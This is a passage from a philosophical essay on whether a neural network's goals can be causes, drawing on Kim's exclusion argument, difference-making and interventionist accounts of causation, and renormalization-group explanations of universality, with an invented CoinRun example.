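In a network, the goal of reaching the coin takes the place of the thirst, and the *forward pass*, the computation that turns one input into one output, takes the place of the brain state. Philosophers arguing about brains have to assume that a complete physical cause exists. For a network, anyone with the weights and the input can check, because a forward pass is a finite list of multiplications and additions. They can print out the list, which contains no mention of a goal, and confirm that it yields the output (or, for a language model, the probability of each next word).

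### Where the replies disagree with Kim

Hardly anyone would deny premise 1 or premise 3 of the network version, because that would mean that goals vary independently of the weights and inputs, or that something outside the arithmetic alters the outputs.

Kim's own solution is to deny premise 2, at least locally. If, within one family of networks, having the goal just is having a certain circuit state, then the goal causes whatever that state causes. But each family then gets its own law, the same drawback as in Kim's jade example.

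Others deny premise 5 and accept a harmless kind of overdetermination. They say that the goal and the circuit are each sufficient for the effect but, unlike two fatal bullets, are not independent of each other.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find a further premise that Kim doesn't state, about when two events count as one. If Fodor's token physicalism is right, an agent's pursuing the coin on some occasion is the same event as a particular computation, so there aren't two causes to compete. But a single event can have some properties that matter to its effects and others that don't. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, uses Fred Dretske's example of a singer who shrieks "Peace and quiet" and breaks a glass. The glass breaks because of the shriek's loudness and pitch, not because of what the words mean. So even if the pursuit and the computation are one event, we can still ask whether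 the goal is causally relevant, like the pitch, or irrelevant, like the meaning.

Most of the replies that matter for networks deny premise 4. Block suggests that the premise may appeal to people because they imagine two sufficient causes each doing 100% of the work, which would add up to more work than there was to do. But if causal laws at several levels each specify a sufficient cause, the work at different levels doesn't add up this way.

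### Why circuits and neurons would go too

The exclusion argument against goals also applies to circuits, because circuits depend on a lower level too. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes a computer at several levels, as electricity flowing through microchips, as binary logical operations, and as software. An artificial neuron belongs to the software. Its activation supervenes on the state of the chip, but it isn't identical with any one pattern of voltages, because the same network can run on chips of different designs. The voltages are sufficient for what happens next. The five premises therefore apply to the neuron and the chip just as they did to the goal and the circuit, and they imply that the neuron causes nothing.

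Block argues that if the exclusion argument were sound, only the lowest level of physics would have causal powers. It is an open question whether there is a lowest level, and if there isn't, nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer telling a court that nobody can say whether cancer ever causes death until physicists settle the matter. Since the lawyer's argument is absurd, Block concludes that premise 4 is false.

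Kim's reply, which Gozzano (2008) examines in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, distinguishes levels from orders. Neurons and molecules are at different levels because molecules are parts of neurons. Orders distinguish properties of the same thing. A sleeping pill, for example, has a first-order chemical property that causes sleep, and the second-order property of having *some* property that causes sleep. Kim applies exclusion only between orders, so a whole may have causal powers that its parts lack, and the causal powers of molecules do not exclude those of neurons.

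This defense works better for biological neurons than for artificial ones. A cell is built from molecules, but an artificial neuron isn't built from transistors in the same way. Having an activation of 0.7 is roughly a matter of some part of the chip being in whatever state stores that number in that design, and this looks like a second-order property of the chip. Someone could preserve the neuron's causal powers by identifying its activation with a particular hardware state for each chip design. But that is Kim's local reduction again, and it can equally be applied to goals, one model family at a time. The exclusion argument therefore gives no reason to believe in circuits but not in goals.

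### Pigeons, monkeys and difference-makers

Rejecting premise 4 doesn't make every higher-level property a cause. The meaning of the singer's words still had no effect on the glass, so we need a test for which higher-level properties are causes.

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red and at nothing else. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, so by premise 4 its being red does nothing. Yablo thought that the cause was instead the target's being red, because citing "scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. He argued that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

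The exact definition relies on the relation between a general property (a determinable, such as red) and its specific versions (determinates, such as scarlet). As Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reports it, a property C is proportional to an effect E when both of these hold:

- for any determinable of C, if something had had the determinable without having C, E would not have happened;
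- for any determinate of C, if something had had C without having that determinate, E would still have happened.

Red meets both conditions. The pigeon wouldn't have pecked if the target had been colored but not red, and it still would have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a red target of another shade.

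Goals may not stand to circuits as red stands to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that determinates of one determinable must exclude one another, so a patch can't be both scarlet and crimson all over. Physical realizers of a mental property don't have to exclude one another. For example, a network could contain two coin-seeking circuits at once.

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep Yablo's idea without relying on that relation. On their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

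- (i) if F were present, G would be present;
- (ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

The first conditional is true when G is present in *all* the closest possible situations where F is present, and the second works the same way. The closest situations are those most similar to the actual one in the respects that matter. List and Menzies adopt David Lewis's theory of such conditionals with one change. Lewis holds that no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself, so (i) is automatically true whenever F and G both occur. List and Menzies let other situations tie with the actual one. A network that had a goal and succeeded once therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy (i), because the goal must also bring success in the equally close alternatives.

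Their main example comes from research on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues. A program read signals from individual neurons in a region of the cortex that encodes plans to reach for things, and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The useful signal was the average firing rate, which many different patterns of individual spikes can produce. If a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, it does, and without that intention it wouldn't. If the exact pattern of spikes had not occurred, the monkey would still have reached, on the natural assumption that some other pattern would have encoded the same intention. So the intention makes the difference to whether the monkey reaches, even though the exact pattern was sufficient for the reach.

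List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Let N be the actual realizer of a higher-level property M, and let B be the effect. Downwards exclusion occurs if and only if M makes a difference to B and B is still present in *some* of the closest situations that have M but lack N. In that case, they call the causal relation between M and B *realization-insensitive*. The relation is *realization-sensitive* if B is absent in *all* of the closest situations that have M but lack N. M and N can then both be causes. Neither the original exclusion principle nor its reverse holds automatically, and which properties are causes depends on the system.

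List later applied the same two conditionals to AI. He asked whether low-level states of the algorithm are always the best causes to cite for what a system does, or whether its goals are sometimes better. He concluded that if a system's actions vary systematically with its goals, the goals are causes.

### Six networks

In this invented example, training on a game like CoinRun can end in any of six weight settings, all about equally far apart. C1, C2 and C3 realize the goal "get the coin", and R1, R2 and R3 realize "go right". Testers first identify each network's goal by some method other than counting coins, so that the result isn't true by definition. They then move the coin and record how often each network reaches it.

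| Weight setting | Goal | Reaches a moved coin | Reaches it in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | get the coin | 95% | 95% |
| C2 | get the coin | 94% | 94% |
| C3 | get the coin | 96% | 40% |
| R1, R2, R3 | go right | about 5% each | about 5% each |

List and Menzies state their conditions for effects that are either present or absent, so we call a network reliable if it reaches the moved coin at least 90% of the time. The actual network, C1, is reliable.

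The network's goal makes the difference to whether it is reliable. All three settings with the coin goal are reliable, which satisfies (i), and all three without it are unreliable, which satisfies (ii). C1 satisfies (i) but fails (ii), because if training had not ended in C1, it might have ended in C2 or C3, and the network would still have been reliable. C2 and C3 fail (ii) for the same reason, so no single weight setting makes the difference, even though each coin-seeking setting is sufficient for reliability.

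The averages follow the same pattern. Replacing C1 with one of the other five settings at random lowers the expected success rate from 95% to 41%. The expected rate stays at 95% when the replacement is chosen at random from the two other settings that share C1's goal, so the drop comes entirely from replacements that change the goal.

In the variant, C3 reaches the coin only 40% of the time. It still has the coin goal according to the testers' independent method, but its mechanism for spotting coins may fail in dark levels. The goal fails condition (i) because one of the closest networks with that goal is unreliable. C1 fails condition (ii) as before, because C2 would also have been reliable. So neither the goal nor the exact weight setting makes the difference.

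Having the mechanism of C1 or C2 falls between these two and does qualify as the cause. List and Menzies give a parallel medical example. If a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, the cause of a patient's recovery is a dose of at least 150 mg, because "more than 50 mg" is too broad and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow.

The test for insensitivity would not expose the problem on its own, because C1's reliability survives a change of realizer to C2. But the goal no longer counts as a difference-maker, since that requires every close realizer to bring about the effect, not just some. This is a causal version of Kim's complaint about projectibility, because what testers learn from C1 and C2 no longer carries over to C3.

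If someone asks instead why C3 is unreliable when other coin-seekers are reliable, the closest alternatives are C1 and C2, and C3's weights explain the difference. The goal can't explain it, because all three networks have that goal. List and Menzies call this upwards exclusion, and Kim's picture is right in cases of this kind.

The verdict also depends on which effect one asks about. If "success" means reaching the moved coin more than 30% of the time, C1, C2 and C3 all succeed, the right-going networks don't, and the goal again makes the difference. A bad realizer like C3 can therefore refute a law that coin-seekers are reliable without refuting a law that they do better than right-goers.

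### Woodward's weaker test

Woodward reaches similar conclusions without denying that the weights are causes. On Woodward's minimal account, X causes Y in given background conditions if at least one intervention that changes the value of X would change Y. An *intervention* is, roughly, a change made to X from outside that affects Y only through X. Replacing C1 with R1 would change the result, so by this standard the goal and the weight setting are both causes of success, and neither excludes the other.

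What distinguishes them is *conditional irrelevance*. Lower-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on higher-level ones, when:

- some interventions on the higher-level variables change the effect;
- some interventions on the lower-level variables change it too;
- once the higher-level variables have a fixed value, no further intervention on the lower-level variables that is compatible with that value changes the effect.

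Given that the target is red, its exact shade is conditionally irrelevant to whether the pigeon pecks. In the original six-network example, the weights are conditionally irrelevant to reliability, given the goal, although the exact success rate still varies with them by a percentage point or two. Woodward expects complete irrelevance to be uncommon and also allows for near-irrelevance, where lower-level details matter only in rare or unusual cases. If only one coin-seeking run in a thousand ended in something like C3, researchers could reasonably keep the law and list the exception.

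As Woodward points out, this requires much more than multiple realizability, because none of the variation among mechanisms with the same goal can make a difference to the effect in question. In the variant, C1, C2 and C3 still realize one goal, but their differences now matter to the effect. Showing that many circuits can share a goal is therefore not enough to show that there is a law about it.

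In the variant, Woodward would advise a mixed explanation that cites both the goal and the mechanism. The goal still matters a good deal, since coin-seekers succeed 76% of the time and right-goers 5%, averaged over the three settings. But the rate among coin-seekers ranges from 40% to 95%, and only the mechanism explains that range. Woodward thinks much of psychology is like this, with facts about the brain still relevant even given all the psychological facts.

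The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects to this approach in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). She argues that Woodward's theory gives no good reason to prefer high-level explanations, and that by its standards low-level ones always represent more of what the effect depends on. Woodward replies that, given conditional irrelevance, the high-level explanation is *no worse* than the low-level one for that effect. He adds that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, and that nobody can write out a stock market's behavior in terms of fundamental physics.

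The second point is weaker for networks, because anyone can write out a forward pass. But one forward pass shows only what the network does on one input. To learn from the arithmetic how behavior varies with the coin's position, someone has to compute forward passes for many positions and find the pattern, and "it heads for the coin" may be the best available summary of the results.

### Ordinary causes and close alternatives

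The stricter tests can rule out a cause just because something else would have had the same effect. Suppose a cigarette sets fire to a haystack, and a match would have done the same. If the closest situations without the cigarette include some with a match, the cigarette didn't make the difference, so on List and Menzies's account it didn't cause the fire. Many ordinary causes are replaceable in this way. Woodward discusses a mathematical version from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a variable Y depends on X and is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It seems absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6 merely because 22 would have had the same effect.

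Backup causes raise a similar problem. If one child breaks a window with a stone, but another child would have broken it otherwise, the first child's throw fails condition (ii) even though it caused the window to break. List and Menzies set such cases aside. They may be hard to avoid in networks, since a network could contain a second circuit that takes over when a researcher disables the first.

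Woodward avoids these results by treating proportionality as a virtue that explanations have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than a condition on being a cause. On this view, the cigarette caused the fire, though "something burning" may be a more informative answer for someone writing safety rules. In *Superproportionality and mind-body relations* (2001), Yablo had already considered the objection that mental states also contain unneeded detail about things outside the head, and replied that a demand this strict "would lay waste to all causal relations". A goal defined partly by a network's training history invites the same objection, because a copy of the weights with a different history would behave the same way.

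The choice of alternatives can also decide the result before anyone runs an experiment. Franklin-Hall describes a color variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so scarlet looks like a perfect difference-maker. A researcher who compares only C1 with R1 is in the same position. Every difference between the two weight settings accompanies the difference in behavior, so the researcher can't tell whether the goal or some peculiarity of C1 is responsible without also testing C2 and C3.

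Defining realizers as exact lists of weights biases the comparison the other way, in the goal's favor. Changing one of C1's weights in the tenth decimal place would then produce a different realizer, even though the agent would play exactly as before. No realizer would ever make the difference to the agent's behavior, so the goal would almost inevitably count as the cause. It is fairer to compare the goal with a mechanism. If C1, C2 and C3 all used the same circuit, and the right-going networks lacked it, having that circuit would make precisely the same difference as having the goal, and Kim would be entitled to say that they are the same property.

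So how well supported the claim is that a goal causes something its circuits do not depends on the range of alternatives considered. List and Menzies say that the relevant range varies with context and that each science has its own rules about it. With neural networks, researchers can replace some of this judgment with data by training a network many times, recording which mechanisms appear and how often, and using those as the close alternatives.

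### Production

Kim could grant all of this and still say that it misses the point. Kim takes causation to be "generation, or effective production and determination", a relation that Kim considers stronger than dependence. On this view, the arithmetic produced the agent's success, and the six networks show only which facts are worth citing in an *explanation* of it.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient in a wide range of circumstances, then it isn't causation. A man's taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't. Difference-making, by contrast, is what randomized experiments detect and what people use to control things. Even if causation does require production, it is doubtful that the circuits produce the output. The printout lists multiplications, but if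 anything generates the output in Kim's sense, it is presumably the current in the chip.

A law about goals doesn't require goals to produce behavior, as long as it predicts behavior and supports counterfactuals. Prediction alone is not enough, because a falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Even if Kim is right about production, goals differ from the needle, because changing an agent's goal requires changing its weights or activations, and those changes can affect what the agent does. Whether they do so in the same way each time depends on how closely the realizers match, and in the variant, C3 does not match the others.

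## Universality: why large-scale behavior can ignore small-scale detail

In the six-network example, a law about coin-seekers held or failed depending on whether three different mechanisms happened to have the same effects. We have not yet seen a reason to expect that they would. Physicists have such a reason in one well-studied case. Certain fluids and magnets, which have almost nothing in common as materials, behave in the same way near a particular temperature. Physicists call this kind of agreement *universality* and explain it with a mathematical method called the *renormalization group*.

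Fodor admitted that he could not say how such different small-scale processes produce stable large-scale regularities. According to Reutlinger's *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, the philosopher Robert Batterman argued in 2000 that the renormalization group explains this. Much of the later debate is about what kind of explanation it provides.

### Fluids and magnets near the critical point

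If someone heats water in a strong sealed vessel, liquid and vapor coexist inside it at different densities. The gap between the densities narrows as the temperature rises and closes at the *critical temperature*, 647 K (374°C), where the distinction between liquid and vapor disappears. Just below that temperature the gap follows a power law:

ρ(liquid) − ρ(vapor) ∝ ε^β, where ε = (Tc − T)/Tc

Here T is the temperature and Tc the critical temperature, so ε measures how far the fluid is from its critical point. The number β, called a *critical exponent*, is about 0.33 for water, so halving ε narrows the gap by about 20%. Carbon dioxide has different molecules and a critical temperature of only 31°C, but its exponent is the same. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) reproduces a 1945 graph by E. A. Guggenheim in which the density curves of eight fluids, each plotted relative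 to its own critical point, fall on a single line.

A magnet loses its magnetization when it reaches a critical temperature. If its atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetization shrinks as ε^β, again with β about 0.33. The density gap and the magnetization are *order parameters*, quantities that are zero on one side of a transition and nonzero on the other. Systems with the same critical exponents form a *universality class*. The fluid and this magnet belong to the three-dimensional Ising class, named after a simple model of a magnet.

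The physicist Leo Kadanoff hypothesized in 1971 that a system's universality class depends only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and Batterman takes this hypothesis as the definition of universality. In a two-dimensional version of the same magnet, β is 1/8, so halving ε reduces the magnetization by only 8%.

Most properties of these materials are not universal. The critical temperature differs between materials, and so does the size of the density gap at a given ε. Kadanoff's hypothesis allows for this variation. If h is the external magnetic field, the magnetization of every magnet in the class is a × m(bh, cε), where the function m is the same for all of them and each material has its own constants a, b and c.

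It can also be hard to tell from measurements alone which systems belong to the same class. Batterman cites data, also from 1971, that give exponents of 0.315 for the Ising model, 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.359 for helium as it becomes a superfluid (a liquid that flows without friction). He puts them all in one class because the values agree within experimental error. Later work put the exponents for the Ising model, carbon dioxide and xenon near 0.33, but physicists now assign superfluid helium to a different class, with an exponent of about 0.35, because its order parameter has two components.

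### Coarse-grain, rescale, repeat

In most conditions, what happens in one part of a fluid is unrelated to what happens a few molecules away. But as the fluid approaches its critical point, the distance over which its parts are correlated, called the *correlation length*, grows without limit. In *Renormalization for Philosophers*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2014) describe water at its critical point as containing bubbles of steam of all sizes, which contain droplets of liquid of all sizes, which contain smaller bubbles, and so on down to the size of molecules. Statistically, the mixture looks the same at every magnification. A direct calculation would have to track correlations among an enormous number of molecules. Between about 1965 and 1975, Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson, Michael Fisher and others found a way to use the self-similarity instead.

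The Ising model is a lattice of sites, each with a *spin* that points up or down, in which neighboring spins have less energy when they agree. The function that gives the energy of every possible arrangement is the *Hamiltonian*. One step of the method goes as follows:

1. Coarse-grain: divide the lattice into blocks and replace each block with a single spin, which points whichever way most of the old ones did. In Kadanoff's illustration, 81 spins become nine.
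2. Rescale: shrink the new lattice until its spins are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Adjust: find the Hamiltonian of the new spins that preserves the large-scale behavior. It will usually have different *couplings*, the numbers that set how strongly spins affect one another.

Physicists then repeat the step. Each repetition moves the system to another point in a space of possible Hamiltonians. A *fixed point* is a Hamiltonian that the step leaves unchanged. Critical systems that end up at the same fixed point are in the same universality class, even if their original Hamiltonians were very different.

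Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, sets out how to tell which differences survive. Close to a fixed point, any small departure from it breaks up into separate components, and each step multiplies a component u by a constant:

u′ = b^y × u

Here b is the factor by which one step enlarges the length scale, and y is a number specific to the component. After n steps the component is b^(ny) times its original size. If y is positive, the component grows and physicists call it *relevant*. If y is negative, it shrinks and is *irrelevant*. If y is zero, it is *marginal*, and determining what happens takes further analysis.

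Suppose two fluids differ in how their energy depends on the order parameter, φ. Physicists write the energy as a series of terms in φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on, with coefficients that vary between fluids. In d dimensions, the term in φ^p has, to a first approximation,

y = p − d(p − 2)/2

For φ⁸ in three dimensions this gives 8 − 9 = −1. If each step doubles the length scale (b = 2), ten steps multiply the coefficient by 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. If the two fluids' coefficients initially differed by 1, they now differ by less than 0.001, and the description has moved only from single molecules to regions about a thousand molecules across. The exact values of y are different at the fixed point that governs real fluids, but the coefficients of the high powers still shrink toward zero there.

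The distance from the critical temperature behaves in the opposite way. In the three-dimensional Ising class its y is about 1.59, so the same ten steps magnify it some 60,000 times. An external magnetic field is also relevant, with a y of about 2.48. The exponent β follows from these two numbers and the dimension:

β = (d − y_field)/y_temperature = (3 − 2.48)/1.59 ≈ 0.33

In two dimensions the corresponding values are 15/8 and 1, and the formula gives 1/8. The calculation uses no property of any particular material, so the answer can be the same for water and a magnet.

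### A smaller example: adding random numbers

The central limit theorem is a purely mathematical example that works in much the same way. It states that the sum of many independent random draws approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, almost regardless of how the single draws are distributed. We can treat this as renormalization if each step adds the draws in pairs and divides each sum by √2, which keeps the spread the same. The normal distribution with mean zero is a fixed point, because adding two independent draws from it and dividing by √2 gives a draw from the same distribution.

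*Excess kurtosis* measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of the normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. For a draw X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, minus 3. The sum of N independent draws from the same distribution has the excess kurtosis of a single draw divided by N. Excess kurtosis times σ⁴ adds up over independent draws, so for the sum it grows in proportion to N, while σ⁴ grows in proportion to N².

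| Kind of draw | 1 draw | Sum of N | Sum of 16 | Sum of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −2 | −2/N | −0.125 | −0.002 |
| Uniform (any value in a range equally likely) | −1.2 | −1.2/N | −0.075 | −0.001 |
| Exponential (such as waiting times between random events) | 6 | 6/N | 0.375 | 0.006 |

Each pairing halves the excess kurtosis. If we measure scale by the number of draws, b is 2 and y is −1, as for φ⁸ above, and ten pairings again leave 1/1,024 of the original difference. Skewness, or lopsidedness, shrinks more slowly, with y = −1/2. An exponential draw has a skewness of 2, and a sum of 1,024 such draws still has a skewness of about 0.06. The mean is relevant because any nonzero mean grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so statisticians subtract it before they start. The variance is marginal because it stays the same.

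### What the convergence depends on

The theorem applies only when the draws have finite variance. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails and infinite variance, and the average of a thousand Cauchy draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw. Sums of Cauchy draws never become normal, because when rescaled they converge to a different fixed point.

The central limit theorem also requires the draws to be independent, or nearly so. Suppose each draw is the sum of an individual part and a part shared by all the draws. As the draws accumulate, the individual parts average out, but the shared part grows in proportion to the number of draws, and its distribution keeps its original shape. Milder dependence doesn't matter if it weakens quickly enough with the distance between draws. At a critical point it weakens too slowly, so the total magnetization of a large block of a critical Ising magnet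 does not follow a bell curve. Critical magnets therefore have their own fixed point.

Even where the theorem applies, it describes typical sums better than extreme ones. The usual normal approximation puts the chance of twenty heads in twenty coin flips at about 1 in 93,000, but the true chance is 1 in 1,048,576.

For fluids and magnets, the main assumptions are that forces act over short distances, that the material has no special structure at sizes between the molecules and the correlation length, and that the temperature is very close to critical. If the temperature moves away from critical, the correlation length becomes finite, and after a few coarse-graining steps the blocks are larger than the correlation length. Each substance then shows its individual behavior again. The universality class also depends on symmetry. If the spins can point in any direction, instead of only up or down,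 the system belongs to a different class, and coarse-graining does not change that.

A theory can also ignore too much. Mean-field theory, an older approach, replaced the neighbors of each spin with their average and predicted β = 0.5 for magnets of any dimension. This universal result was wrong for real three-dimensional magnets because the theory left out the fluctuations that dominate near the critical point.

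### Irrelevant details or common features?

Batterman begins by distinguishing two questions about rainbows. The first is why a particular rainbow has its spacing and brightness, and the answer might mention the sizes of the drops in that shower. The second is why all rainbows show the same pattern although the drops vary. Batterman doubts that answering the first question for every rainbow there has been would answer the second. He quotes Fisher, who similarly argues that even if a big enough computer solved the basic equations of quantum mechanics for a material and produced the right exponent, physicists would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

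On Batterman's account, the renormalization group explains this by showing that the other details make no difference. Physicists can gradually change the Hamiltonian of nickel into that of iron, or add forces between next-nearest neighbors, and the critical behavior stays the same. He thinks this stability needs explaining, and that explaining it is a different kind of task from deriving what a given system does.

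Reutlinger disagrees. In a passage that Batterman quotes, Reutlinger describes these explanations as ordinary in that they find features the different systems share. Gases made of different molecules obey the same gas law because the average energy of the molecules' motion plays the same role in each gas. Water and a magnet share an exponent because they have the same dimension and symmetry. Marc Lange defends much the same view and asks why an explanation should also have to show why those features are the ones that matter.

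Batterman replies that this is exactly what needs explaining. He seems right that naming the shared features isn't enough. Water and iron have many features in common, such as being made of atoms, most of which don't affect the exponent. But Reutlinger's side can accept this and treat the calculation as the part of the explanation that connects the shared features to the behavior. By showing that nothing except dimension and symmetry affects the exponent, physicists also show that dimension and symmetry are enough to determine it for systems at the critical point. The two sides therefore seem to be describing one explanation in different ways, rather than two kinds of explanation.

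Franklin makes the combination explicit with a story about a traveler who finds that in every house she visits, the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. Every family gives a different reason, such as to make the child taller or cleverer, or to keep the child's head cool. Each reason might be true of its own family, but together they make the custom look like a coincidence. For Franklin, a good explanation of common behavior identifies something the systems share and shows that it is sufficient for the behavior. A diagram of Hamiltonians converging on a fixed point does this only if there is reason to think that the starting Hamiltonians represent the actual systems.

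Franklin argues that the block-spin method fails this last requirement. In practice physicists apply it to one representative model per class, such as the Ising model, and don't show that xenon or carbon dioxide would flow to the same fixed point. Franklin prefers the field-theoretic approach, which starts from a more abstract Hamiltonian written in terms of the order parameter. Physicists can then show that extra terms are irrelevant for any system of the right dimension and symmetry. Batterman objects that this Hamiltonian already leaves out the details that distinguish one substance from another, so starting from it assumes the universality that needs explaining. Each is right that the other's preferred method has a gap. Franklin concedes that nobody can in practice write down the irrelevant terms for particular fluids, though there are good theoretical grounds for thinking that they fade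 away.

### Universality and reduction

Batterman has also argued that the explanation can't be reduced to facts about the molecules. One reason he gives is that exact self-similarity requires an infinite correlation length, and hence an infinite system, but a kettle contains a finite number of molecules. If the explanation depends essentially on the system being infinite, it is hard to see how it could follow from facts about the molecules in a real kettle.

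Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, answers that real fluids need only be self-similar over a wide range of sizes, and that the infinite limit is an approximation that makes the mathematics easier. The central limit theorem also describes a limit that no sum reaches, which causes no trouble because the error at 1,024 draws is small and known. Saatsi and Reutlinger, in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, also reject the argument from infinite limits, and *Explaining universality* argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems.

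Franklin then uses small-scale facts to explain the self-similarity. Under ordinary conditions, turning liquid into vapor takes extra energy, which limits how bubbles form and grow. At the critical point, that extra energy falls to zero and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so bubbles can grow to any size. They scatter light, which turns the clear fluid milky. In a magnet, patches of aligned spins can grow to any size for a comparable reason. Franklin admits that the argument is qualitative, but it shows which molecular facts allow physicists to ignore the rest.

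Franklin remarks that systems in a class must share the relevant features, but the processes that make their other features irrelevant may vary from system to system, as long as those features do become irrelevant. If this is right, a law could cover networks with different mechanisms even if there were no single reason why their differences didn't matter.

Butterfield and Bouatta see even less conflict. They argue that universality is multiple realizability, since very different systems can have an exponent of the same value. Like Sober, they think multiple realizability is no obstacle to reduction. They use Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which relies on bridge laws like the one Fodor attacked, but they treat these laws as definitions and allow the derivation to be approximate. On their view, the renormalization group provides a family of such reductions that all use a similar procedure.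 This partly answers Kim, who expected a law with unlike realizers to break up into separate local laws. Each system still needs its own derivation, but the common procedure explains why the derivations reach the same result.

Reutlinger (2017), in *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, also takes these explanations to be reductive. Franklin (2019), in *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, extends the approach beyond the physics of critical points, with electrical conductors as the main example. Franklin concludes that multiple realization is commonplace and has reductive explanations, but that these follow a strategy of their own. So one can hold both that the high-level explanation is the best one available and that the parts account for why it works, which is all that Loewer's modest kind of autonomy requires.

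### Whether the explanation is causal

Batterman originally held that explanations of universality are not causal, because they leave out causal details. Reutlinger points out that causal explanations routinely do this too. An economist can cite the causes of a price rise without mentioning anyone's neurons. But Reutlinger agrees with Batterman's conclusion for a different reason. The explanation depends on mathematical operations that turn one Hamiltonian into another, and the first Hamiltonian doesn't precede or cause the second. Both represent the same fluid. Accounts of causal explanation also tend to concern one kind of system at a time, and Reutlinger doubts that they can easily explain why two systems with different causal workings behave alike.

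Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, thinks this case is unproven. The original Hamiltonian describes how the parts of a system interact, which is causal information, and a coarse-grained Hamiltonian describes the same process at lower resolution. Sullivan sees no reason why lowering the resolution should make the information stop being causal. Comparisons between systems can be causal too. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, but they have similar fur and claws, and both are blind. Biologists explain the resemblance by the similar habitats in which the two evolved, and ignore most of each population's history.

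The moles are a closer parallel to trained networks than the fluids are, because training, like evolution, shapes separate systems under similar pressures. But a goal-level law could hold under either verdict. Researchers can find out whether an agent's goal makes a difference to its path by intervening on that agent. Why the same goal makes the same difference in many agents is a separate question, and the answer could be mathematical, as it is for sums of coin flips.

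### What an explanation of shared goals would need

Suppose the 500 right-going agents imagined earlier had come from many different seeds, sizes and architectures instead of one training setup. Computing every forward pass would correctly explain why each agent goes right, but their agreement would still look like a coincidence.

To meet Batterman's standard, researchers would have to specify a range of changes to the agents, show that the behavior is stable under them, and explain why the stability ends where it does. The CoinRun experiments suggest where to look, because a new seed made little difference to the agents, while a small change in the training levels made a large one. In renormalization-group terms, the seed looks irrelevant and the mix of training levels looks relevant. This is only an analogy until somebody derives it, much as the agreement among the eight fluids on Guggenheim's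 graph was unexplained in 1945.

On Reutlinger's approach, we need a feature that the 500 agents share and that helps explain why they go right. Training with the coin always on the right can be only part of the explanation, because the same training is compatible with going to the coin or going to the wall. Something about the architectures or the learning algorithm would have to account for the rest. Franklin would add that the explanation must apply to the agents themselves and not just to a simplified model of them, and that facts about their circuits should explain why their remaining differences don't affect this behavior. Butterfield and Bouatta would want the law to follow, at least approximately, from the weights and a definition of the goal. None of them would require the agents to have the same circuit.

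However, a neural network may lack the averaging that makes sums of random numbers alike. If an agent's direction of travel depends on many small, nearly independent contributions, the peculiarities of each should matter little. But if it depends on one circuit, nothing averages out, and a quirk of that circuit will show up in the behavior just as the shared part of the draws did. A law that is accurate for typical levels could also be as far off in unusual ones as the normal curve is for twenty heads in a row.

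Physicists also had an easier time deciding what to group together. In a lattice, the spins that affect each other most are neighbors, so square blocks are a natural choice. There is no similarly obvious way to tell which of a network's activations belong together as a goal or a belief, and researchers would have to find that grouping before they could ask which properties remain after it is applied.

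## What physics-style theories of deep learning have shown to be universal

Some large-scale quantities are averages over many examples, which researchers can compute without deciding which activations to group together. The most closely watched number in deep learning, the *loss*, is one of these averages. It measures the error that training reduces, which for a language model is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Training loss* is the average over the examples the network learned from, and *test loss* is the average over new examples of the same kind.

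The loss follows simple laws across networks that differ in many details, and physicists have derived such laws for idealized cases. If goals behaved like the loss, a law about them could leave out most of the differences between networks.

### Laws for averages

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. They observe that the most lawful quantities tend to be aggregates over many weights and examples. Their main cases include these:

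| Quantity | Regularity | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Falls as a power of computation, data and network size | Nobody can reliably predict the exponents in advance |
| Sharpness (how strongly the loss curves as the weights change) | Rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays there | Clearest when each step uses all the data; the rise lacks a full explanation |
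| Last-layer activations of a classifier | Cluster by class, with the class averages equally far apart | Theory explains this for one common loss with mild regularization |
| First-layer weights | Line up with the input directions that most affect the output | An inexact rule of thumb |

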